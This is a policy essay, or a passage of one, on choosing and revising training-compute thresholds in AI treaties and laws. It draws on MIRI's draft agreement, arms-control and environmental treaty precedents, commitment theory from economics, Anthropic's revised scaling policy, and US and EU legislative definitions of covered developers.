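The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team wanted a limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, with room for better algorithms. MIRI expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect, and cited a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. By then, 10^24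 FLOP would achieve what had taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 at the start. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the equivalent would be 10^25 to 10^26, and the safety margin would be gone before the treaty began. MIRI noted that recent data pointed to a fall faster than threefold a year.

The lower line, 10^22 FLOP, is based mostly on practical considerations. The most chips that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities is sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. They would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that inspectors might notice. Scher and colleagues add that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far.

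MIRI acknowledges that both numbers are gambles. With the upper one, the world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to produce a superintelligence using the methods and data available before the agreement. With the lower one, it would be betting that secret research after the agreement won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. MIRI argues for low limits by comparing the situation to driving in fog with a cliff known to be ahead, where the driver should brake. That is a good reason for caution, but not for choosing 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

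A technical body would test the models trained under inspection and propose new limits when the results justified them. Its head, the Director-General, could change the compute limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Full amendments would need only the Council's consensus, so these two governments could change the treaty for every other party.

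The tests would show only what known methods can do, because every lawful model above 10^22 FLOP would use approved methods. A secret laboratory with a much better method would not submit its models, so the body would have to learn of such progress from intelligence or whistleblowers. Otherwise, it might conclude from its own tests that the limits were still safe.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It does protect against a vote to raise them, but it also lets a veto block a reduction, and an unchanged limit becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and China or the United States rejects the change after 30 days. The limit returns to 10^24. If methods improve threefold a year, two years of deadlock have the same effect as raising the limit ninefold. The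 draft's ban on research into better methods is meant to slow this improvement, so the veto does less harm if the ban works.

A rule that treated cuts and increases differently would fit the authors' aims better. An emergency cut could stand until both Council members voted to reverse it, while any increase would need both votes. The risk is that a biased Director-General could then do lasting damage. Removing a Director-General presumably needs consensus too, so either member could protect one whose cuts mainly hurt the other. Limiting emergency cuts to, say, a factor of three per year would reduce that risk.

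Sudden changes to the limits also create a risk that doesn't arise under the ozone treaty. Under the draft, the parties must assume that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A party that discovers such training must halt it until the technical body approves it, and other states may use force as a last resort. If the Director-General suddenly lowered the limit, a large project could exceed it without having changed anything. The draft should include rules for training already under way, because otherwise a correction meant to improve safety could start a crisis.

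### Other proposals for AI treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose starting thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Most use the threshold to decide which models need oversight, and some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may work. The table lists these proposals and two later ones, with the revision procedure where the review or the proposal describes one.

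| Proposal | Compute lines (FLOP) | How the numbers would change |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | The parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold |
| Bilge | 10^23; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | None described |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | None described |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | None described |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Ban above 10^25 | Expert panel, guided by capability tests |
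| Scher and colleagues | Inspection from 10^22; ban above 10^24 | Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China |

Scholefield and colleagues report that proposals generally accept the need for periodic revision. Giving somebody the power to make the revisions is much harder than accepting that need. Even with the yearly meeting in Geneva, it is still undecided what vote would change the number and whether a state that lost the vote would be bound.

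In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposals that give no figures mainly cover how to verify an agreement and leave the number to negotiators. This is reasonable for technical studies, but a body with the power to lower a limit also needs to know the lowest limit inspectors can check.

Andrea Miotti co-wrote the 2023 proposal with the 10^21 threshold, then co-wrote a 2025 proposal that put licensing at 10^25 and a ban at 10^27. The lowest threshold had risen ten-thousandfold in two years, although better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. The two plans have different designs, so this isn't simply a correction. But a treaty signed in 2023 with the first number and no workable revision clause would have bound its parties to a threshold that Miotti himself no longer proposed two years later.

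### Choosing among the devices

The table compares the devices on how fast they work and on who could misuse them.

| Device | Time to take effect | Who controls the evidence | Can it loosen limits? | How someone could block or capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | 8–10 months after adoption, plus 6 months' notice | Expert panels appointed by the parties | Yes, but it rarely has | Half of either group of countries can block |
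| Tacit acceptance (MARPOL) | At least 16 months after adoption | Governments, with studies from IMO and industry | Yes | A third of parties or half of world tonnage can block; objectors can opt out |
| Changes to the chemical weapons lists | About 20 months in 2018–2020 | The treaty organisation and its Council | Yes | One objection forces a conference vote |
| Index | Immediate | Whoever measures the input | Yes, unless the formula moves one way | Hard to block, but a biased input moves the limit |
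| Expiry date | On the date | Nobody in particular | Yes, by ending the limit | Anyone who prefers no limit can stall |
| MIRI's draft | Immediate for 30 days | The technical body | Yes | The United States or China can veto |

If the drift is threefold a year, a limit will be about twice as high as it should be after eight months and six times as high after 20. If the drift is tenfold, it will be about five times as high after eight months and 46 times as high after 20. An ozone-style procedure could therefore cope with the slower rate, but none of the older procedures could keep up with the faster one by changing a single number each time.

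The ozone treaty's adjustments suggest a way round this, because they can change a whole schedule of future limits. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties set both the cut for 1994 and the phase-out for 1996. An AI treaty could start with a limit that fell by a factor of three each year and let the parties adjust the schedule when measurements showed a different rate. If they decided late, the limit would be wrong only by the difference between the expected and actual rates. For example, if the limit should have fallen by a factor of ten each year, a year's delay would leave it off by a factor of about three, whereas a fixed limit would be off by a factor of ten.

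A schedule of this kind would still need independent measurement, which would be harder for an AI treaty than it was for the ozone treaty. Atmospheric scientists could measure the ozone layer without the chemical companies' permission, but the best evidence about training methods is held by the companies and states that the limit would restrict. Experts would need access to their models and records, including unreleased ones, and refusing that access would give a party another way to delay a stricter limit.

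## Does a commitment that can be revised still bind anyone?

If a treaty body can change a limit, every developer knows the limit may move. A company that expects a higher limit next year may order the chips now and lobby later. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with inflation, and political scientists have applied their ideas to treaties. Their models suggest that a revisable commitment can still bind, but only if revising it carries some penalty or the power to revise is limited.

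### Why officials break promises that were good when they made them

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the government pays for the dams.

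People's choices in the first period depend on the policy they expect in the second. An official who waits until the second period to pick the best policy ignores this effect, because those choices have already been made. If the official had to set both policies at the start, they would take it into account. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expectations don't influence early behaviour, or if that behaviour doesn't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that officials needn't be stupid or evil for this problem to arise.

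Their best-known example is inflation:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, λ is a positive constant and u* is the unemployment that remains when people predict inflation correctly. Officials can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. People who understand this come to expect the extra inflation, so the country gets more inflation and unemployment stays at u*.

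A compute limit could fail the same way as the promise about dams. A company might build a data centre far larger than the limit allows, expecting the government to raise the limit once thousands of jobs depend on it.

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone notices when an official breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. In that time, a compute threshold could become a hundred times too high if it drifted tenfold a year. But their theory allows a rule to specify in advance how policy will respond to what officials observe, so a limit that falls according to a published formula is still a rule in their sense.

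### A rule with a costly way out

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little for the economy when a shock hits. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would also harm the government. That harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal except in an extreme crisis. The banker knows this, and gives in to the government during such a crisis to avoid being dismissed.

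A legislature could treat an AI agency the same way. The agency would keep the threshold fixed despite everyday complaints, while the legislature could overrule it through a slow and public procedure. If the threshold became badly wrong, the agency would have a reason to correct it before the legislature stepped in, so the override could work without being used.

The severity of the consequences also affects who will commit. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because reneging on them has such severe consequences.

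### Freedom within a fixed bound

A law can allow any choice up to a certain point and none beyond it, instead of penalizing departures. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out when this is the best arrangement in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. In their model, a person decides how much freedom to leave their future self. Later, the person will learn how badly they need money, which nobody else can verify, but will also be tempted to overspend.

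Let θ be the true strength of the need, c present spending and k saving. U(c) is the benefit of spending and W(k) the benefit of saving. The earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k). The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1, so it gives the future too little weight.

The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and for many plausible patterns of need that is the only restriction. A minimum helps because no real need can justify the lowest amounts a tempted person would save. Suppose the need never exceeds 1.5 and β is 0.75. A tempted person with a need of 1.2 acts like an untempted person with a need of 1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6. Since no real need is that high, forbidding the choice loses nothing. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

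Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could support spending caps for governments. An AI law could similarly let an agency set its threshold anywhere up to a cap of 10^26 FLOP, if no honest reading of the evidence would support a higher one. The cap would have to change on a schedule, because improvements in algorithms last, unlike a bad year for a government. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to persistent shocks, which is closer to the case of a compute threshold.

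Discretion is useful in this model only because outsiders can't verify the need. If they could, the parties could write it into the contract. A law should therefore use a formula for whatever outsiders can measure and leave discretion for the rest. With AI, only the developers know much of what outsiders can't measure, and they also have the most to gain from a loose threshold.

### When revision beats a fixed number: an illustration

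A small model with assumed numbers illustrates how drift and temptation trade off. Let e be the error in a threshold, in orders of magnitude, so that e is 1 if the threshold is ten times as high as it should be, 0.3 if it is twice as high, and −1 if it is a tenth as high. The harm is e², so a tenfold error is about eleven times as bad as a twofold one.

Suppose lawmakers start with the right number and build the drift they expect into the rule. The remaining drift is unpredictable, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, so a fixed rule has an expected loss of s². If officials can revise the number freely, they remove this drift, but temptation or lobbying moves the number by b, so the loss is b².

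If s is 0.5, a typical error is about threefold and the fixed rule has a loss of 0.25. Free revision is better than the fixed rule if b is 0.3 (a twofold bias), with a loss of 0.09, but worse if b is 0.7 (a fivefold bias), with a loss of 0.49.

If officials can override the fixed rule at a penalty of c, measured in the same units as the loss, overriding replaces a loss of e² with one of b² + c. It is therefore worthwhile only when e² is greater than b² + c. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.15, the squared error has to exceed 0.64, which means the line is more than six times too high or too low. If the drift follows a bell curve, this happens about 11% of the time.

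| Arrangement (s = 0.5) | Expected loss if b = 0.3 | Expected loss if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Free revision | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Fixed rule with an override, c = 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The override is the best option when the bias is large and nearly as good as free revision when the bias is small. That makes it attractive to lawmakers who don't know how much pressure their officials will face.

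However, these figures assume that whoever decides to override cares about the public's loss. Suppose the lobbied officials decide, and want the line set b higher than it should be. They will override whenever (e − b)² exceeds c. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.15, they would replace even a correct line. To prevent that, c has to be at least b², or 0.49. Even at 0.49, they would loosen any line that was slightly too strict, but wouldn't tighten a lax one until it was about 25 times too high. This is a good reason to give one body the power to reopen the number and another the power to choose the new one.

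An s of 0.5 is realistic for about a year. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the true rate is twofold to fiftyfold a year. If a law already lowered its line tenfold a year, and the unknown true rate stayed constant, that interval would imply an s of about 0.55 after one year and 1.1 after two. For about 15 months, the scheduled line would have a smaller error than a revision with a bias of 0.7. It would have a smaller error than a revision with a bias of 0.3 for less than seven months. A flat line would have a larger error than even the more biased revision after about seven months.

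The model leaves out rivals who react. If one country doubles its limit, others may do the same, and the first may then come under pressure to raise its limit again, so b wouldn't stay constant. The model also leaves out irreversible errors. Squaring the error penalizes a limit that is too high no more than one that is equally too low, and lets good years make up for bad ones. Neither assumption is reasonable for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, where lawmakers should give much more weight to the error of setting it too high.

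### Escape clauses and expiry dates in treaties

Governments can write a treaty so that a country must give something up to depart from its terms. Almost all trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why a government would want to give its partners this option.

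In their model, two governments repeatedly choose how much to protect their own industries. Each would like to protect its own while the other keeps its markets open. The threat of retaliation usually deters them, but neither can predict how much political pressure it will face at home. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement, and retaliation may end it for good. An escape clause lets that government protect the industry for a while, accept a penalty and return to the agreement. Under the main post-war trade agreement, a government using such a clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporting country or accept equivalent retaliation.

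If the penalty for using an escape clause is too light, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, a government in serious trouble abandons the whole agreement instead. A government that accepts a moderate penalty also shows that it intends to comply again. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can later suspend temporarily.

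An escape clause works for tariffs because a government can remove a tariff next year. A country that used one to train a forbidden model would still have the model when the escape period ended. Rosendorff and Milner point out that some arms control agreements, including the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons, have no such clause. For AI, a paid exemption makes more sense for reporting and testing duties than for a limit on what anyone may build.

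Expiry dates provide a different kind of flexibility. Barbara Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits. They sign for a limited time, learn from experience and then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are, the more useful a limited term is. But results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and the more they do, the less the states learn.

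Errors in compute estimates limit how short the term of a compute treaty should be. If a threshold drifts tenfold a year, the average error in Epoch AI's score-based compute estimates equals about four months of drift, so parties who renegotiated more often than every four months would mostly be arguing over estimation error.

Decent evidence suggests that governments behave roughly as Koremenos expects. Her later *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found in a random sample of agreements that states choose limited durations more often when uncertainty is high. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that more than half of the agreements in a sample of 234 have a limited duration.

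Her example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota, shows how an expiry date can make a promise more believable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A permanent division would have given one side or the other a strong reason to refuse or to cheat. Because the division lasted only a few years, every party could do better by complying. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

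### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

The main case in Koremenos's 2001 article is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Onderco tells the treaty's history in detail in *Networked Nonproliferation*. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a treaty with no end date. America's European allies objected, partly because nuclear technology was changing fast. A German official worried that his country's industry would fall behind. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst if nobody could adjust it.

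Italy wanted a renewable term with an easy exit at the end of each period, but the Soviet Union rejected the easy exit. Germany preferred a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

By the time of that conference, in 1995, the European allies no longer objected to a permanent treaty. Onderco attributes this partly to learning, but also to American military aid, security guarantees and a growing distaste for nuclear weapons. The opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, which complained mainly that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Critics proposed conditional or rolling extensions to keep pressure on those powers to disarm.

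According to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995), 175 of the 178 parties attended, and on 11 May they made the treaty permanent without a vote. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that Indonesia and South Africa had proposed linking the extension to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. That package won so much support that nobody needed to count votes. The decision, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), notes that a majority exists for indefinite extension.

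The last NPT review conference to agree on a final document was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026), and those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each failure to a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Experts cited in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) think the treaty survives with diminished legitimacy. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

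One likely reason is that the countries without nuclear weapons gave up most of their leverage in 1995. Until then, the nuclear powers needed a majority to keep the treaty going. Since then, the treaty has continued whether or not a review succeeds, and a final document needs unanimous approval, so one country can block it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the parties did agree in 2010. An AI treaty could preserve the leverage by running for fixed terms, each renewable by a majority so that a single opponent couldn't end it.

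### Anthropic revises its own pledge

Companies also make commitments, and they can usually change them without asking anyone. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

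Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because less careful rivals would continue and set the pace. It also argued that tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Critics thought the company was giving up a promise because keeping it had become a burden. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) described the change in those terms, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

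An outsider could have begun to tell recalibration from retreat by looking at Anthropic's reasons for the change. Imprecise tests are a real problem, but they justify better tests or a wider safety margin, not dropping the promise to pause. The argument about rivals does explain dropping it. That could count as recalibration if the pledge was meant to reduce the total risk from AI, because a pause that only handed the lead to a careless rival might have defeated that purpose. But if the pledge was meant to ensure that Anthropic itself never built a model it couldn't make safe, the company abandoned that purpose.

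The outsider could also have checked whether Anthropic had stated in advance what would justify a change. To some extent it had. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. Using this exception would have invited people to ask which rival and which capability Anthropic meant, and rewriting the policy avoided those questions.

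The new condition is harder to check than the old pledge. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether it has a "significant" lead, because leading developers keep their best models private for a time and rankings vary from test to test. The policy would be more credible if it specified the measure, the size of the lead and an outside body to judge it. It would also be more credible if future changes needed outside approval, which they currently do not.

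Anthropic's later behaviour also provides some evidence of why it dropped the pledge. The company should welcome a law that binds everyone if it dropped the pledge only because rivals wouldn't match it, but resist one if it simply wanted freedom to build. Amodei's November 2026 proposal for a regulator that could halt unsafe models fits the more favourable explanation, and so does Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks over safety concerns. But supporting a bill is much easier than obeying a law, and nobody could have relied on the delay in advance, because the company was free not to delay.

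### Do parties leave rules that no longer fit?

Some people conclude from cases like this that rigid promises are generally less credible than flexible ones. A promise that becomes absurd won't last, so nobody should believe it in the first place. Rosendorff and Milner's model supports this when the penalty for escape is too high, and the Italian delegate made the same point about the iron corset. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that a state that expects to become more powerful loses by accepting high exit costs. A country that is behind in AI chips but catching up might therefore refuse to sign a permanent limit.

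The evidence on rigid rules is mixed, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been permanent since 1995, and nearly every country still belongs to it despite three failed reviews in a row. Parties can also change a treaty without having lost interest in it. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, find that governments renegotiate investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences of what they signed. Koremenos warns against treating a treaty's long duration as a sign of strong commitment, because some permanent treaties are so vague that they require little.

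Parties leave an AI threshold that has become too strict, but they have no reason to leave one that has become too lax. When better algorithms make a fixed compute limit too high for its purpose, a developer can easily comply while building the systems the limit was meant to prevent. The promise to stay under the limit remains credible because keeping it requires no sacrifice, but it no longer protects anyone.

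The risk of exit is therefore greater for a limit that falls automatically. Under the schedule that lowers the limit tenfold a year, the uncertainty implied by Epoch AI's interval means there is about a 3% chance that the limit is at least ten times too low after one year, and about an 18% chance after two. A country under such a limit would have a strong reason to leave. A review before the second year would give it an alternative, and if the treaty required published evidence for raising the limit, the other parties could check whether the country had a good case or was only giving in to temptation.

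## How should a first number be chosen when the measurements are poor?

Reviews, formulas and escape clauses all start from a first number, which lawmakers have to choose before good data exist. Some error is unavoidable at that point, but they can decide whether they would rather risk setting the number too high or too low.

### Choosing which error to risk

Suppose officials want to draw a line at the amount of compute where models become dangerous. Their best guess is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Let a be the harm for each order of magnitude by which the line turns out too high, and b the harm for each order of magnitude by which it turns out too low. Raising the line slightly does harm if it is already too high and good if it is too low. The two effects balance where

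P = b / (a + b)

Here P is the chance that the line is too high. If a line that is too high does four times as much harm as one that is too low, P is 1/5, so officials should set the line where they think it has a 20% chance of being too high. Shops use the same formula to decide how much fresh food to order.

The table applies the formula to two levels of uncertainty, assuming that the officials' beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

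| Harm if too high : harm if too low | Chance of being too high at the best line | Best line if the typical error is threefold | Best line if it is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 80% | 8.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 4 : 1 | 20% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

When both errors do equal harm, officials should use their best guess, however uncertain it is. When one does more harm, poor data are a reason to move the threshold towards the less harmful error, and the worse the data, the further it should move.

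For a scope threshold, the ratio depends mostly on what happens to a model above the threshold. A duty to publish a report is a light burden, so covering a harmless model does little damage. A developer's right to rebut the presumption also makes a low threshold less burdensome, while an official's power to designate missed models makes a high one less dangerous. California's threshold is ten times Europe's, though by this reasoning it should be lower, because California's duties are lighter and its officials can't designate a missed model.

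A limit belongs nearer the bottom row if crossing it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. MIRI reasoned this way when it put its proposed limit well below the level at which it expects danger. But the formula can't determine the limit, because nobody knows their own uncertainty precisely enough. In the bottom row, raising the typical error from threefold to tenfold lowers the best limit about fifteenfold, so two governments could agree on the best guess and still want very different limits.

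### Strict first or loose first?

A low scope threshold gives officials evidence about whether it is too low. If they start at 10^25 and receive dozens of reports on models between 10^25 and 10^26, they can see whether those models needed attention. Starting at 10^26 would give them no reports from that range, and an accident may be the first sign that the threshold was too high. This favours starting with a low threshold and raising it later, provided that the duties are light.

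A strict initial limit produces less evidence than a loose one because it forbids the training runs that would show whether it is too strict. A loose limit allows those runs, but they could cause the disaster that the limit was meant to prevent. Where that disaster is plausible, starting with a strict limit is still better, though a treaty that does so needs another source of evidence, such as a few closely inspected runs above the limit.

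A lenient start makes sense when early mistakes are small and reversible, or when firms would need services that barely exist yet. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June 2026, would require large developers to hire independent evaluators within six months of a law's enactment. Anthropic concedes that the market for such evaluators is not mature, and suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement.

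Anthropic is also starting with a loose rule for itself. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained advanced model in research on later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Trying the shorter wait first is sensible if a wait that proves too short does no permanent damage, but that is hard to know beforehand.

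How long each error takes to correct also matters. Suppose a line that is too low does as much harm per year as one that is too high, but officials need one year to raise the line and four to lower it. Starting too high then does four times as much total harm.

There is little evidence on whether it is politically easier to loosen or tighten a threshold, because nobody appears to have moved a compute threshold in an AI law once it was in force. While California's SB 53 was still a bill, most of the recorded changes weakened it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that lawmakers cut penalties, raised the revenue threshold, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

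New York's RAISE Act at first covered only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, along with models distilled from them. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. The first change brought more developers under the law, though the second let some out.

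The hacking incidents of summer 2026 seem to have made tightening easier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that political power has shifted towards supporters of safety rules, citing among other evidence a report that Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections. But California's experts apparently left the 10^26 figure unchanged, so an accident may help people tighten only the rules whose weaknesses it exposed.

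Loosening a threshold is probably easier than tightening it in an ordinary year, since firms know what a rule costs them and can ask for relief. That supports starting with a low scope threshold. The main risk is that each firm covered by a low threshold may oppose the whole law, so a legislature that wants one has a political as well as an economic reason to exempt small companies.

### Alternatives to a single compute line

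A single compute figure once seemed enough because regulators could tell from companies' chip and energy use which ones were scaling up pretraining, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. The simplicity of a single figure still appeals to legislators. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release for any developer above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

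A developer can use distillation to stay under a compute threshold if only the small model's compute counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" and finds it in counting rules recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also suggests that lawmakers regulate developers or families of related models, because two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning and repeating every test on both may be impractical.

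Lawmakers have also tried adding a minimum cost. Critics of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, warned that its 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover more models as compute got cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an amendment therefore limited the bill to models costing at least $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of compute halves, it buys 2.9 × 10^26. A cost floor therefore keeps small firms outside the law as hardware improves, but it also raises the amount of compute a model needs to be covered, which is the wrong direction for a law meant to identify a fixed level of capability.

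Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the trigger on the company instead of the model, so that a company is covered once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set figure. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their risky products change quickly. At the time of their 2025 paper, five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending test could identify them without estimates of the FLOP they used.

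The strongest argument for this design is that some dangers don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a firm might fail to protect a new training method. A regulator who oversees the company can ask about both. The design also still works if a developer learns to build the same model with less compute, as long as the company keeps spending.

A threshold based on company spending fails when a small company makes a breakthrough or copies one. A ten-person firm that fine-tunes a stolen or openly released model to give advice on biological weapons would spend far too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only ones, so another law could deal with that firm. But the officials who run the company-based system would have no routine way of noticing it.

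A threshold could instead be tied to the largest training runs, like the automatic rule that Erben and colleagues considered for Europe. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known run, it would now be 5 × 10^25. But if one company then trained a model with 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and previously covered models below that would be exempt without having become any safer. Using the median of several companies' largest runs would reduce the effect of a single large run. If the five leading companies' largest runs were 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.8 × 10^26, a tenth of the median would be 2 × 10^25, even if the first company's run grew twentyfold. Officials would still need honest figures from all five companies.

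A law can combine several triggers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the main ones, including technical inputs (such as compute), measured capability, and how people use a model. As with a set of capability tests, the most important choice is whether a model must meet any one of the triggers or all of them. Requiring only one catches more harmless models, so it suits light duties. Requiring all of them misses more dangerous models, so it suits a prohibition whose drafters worry more about banning harmless models than about missing dangerous ones.

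The last option is a provisional threshold that expires unless somebody measures again. As with an expiring treaty limit, it is better for the threshold to fall to a stricter value, say from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 after two years, than to disappear. But this would also hurt companies near the threshold if the regulator was merely slow or short of money, so a law should let a court briefly extend the old threshold when companies have handed over their data and the regulator has not used it.

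### Compute joined to company size

Anthropic's framework combines compute with size. Its definition of a covered developer has two conditions, and a company must meet both:

- It develops AI models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The table applies this clause and three others to four invented companies. It relies on *Congress moves at tech pace* for its description of the federal FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The bill covers only developers with a model above 10^26, and heavier duties begin at higher levels of revenue and spending.

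| Company's largest model, yearly AI revenue and yearly AI research spending | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million, $200 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes, but not as a large developer | Yes, at least the basic duties | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion, $8 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
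| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 billion, $8 billion | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No | No |

The first company is the startup that critics of a low threshold worry about, and Anthropic's size test exempts it. The second is a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, used revenue alone and would have let such a laboratory train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. Anthropic's clause covers the laboratory because it also has a spending condition.

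The third company shows the effect of the lower compute threshold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models did use less than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's framework would cover many models that the state thresholds do not, including its own. The fourth company has the same revenue and budget but better methods, and it is not covered because it does not meet the compute condition. A spending trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it.

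A test based on a firm's size exempts firms that can't easily pay for compliance, regardless of how dangerous their models are. That may be fair, but better measurement of compute won't bring a small firm's dangerous model under the law, because the exemption is deliberate.

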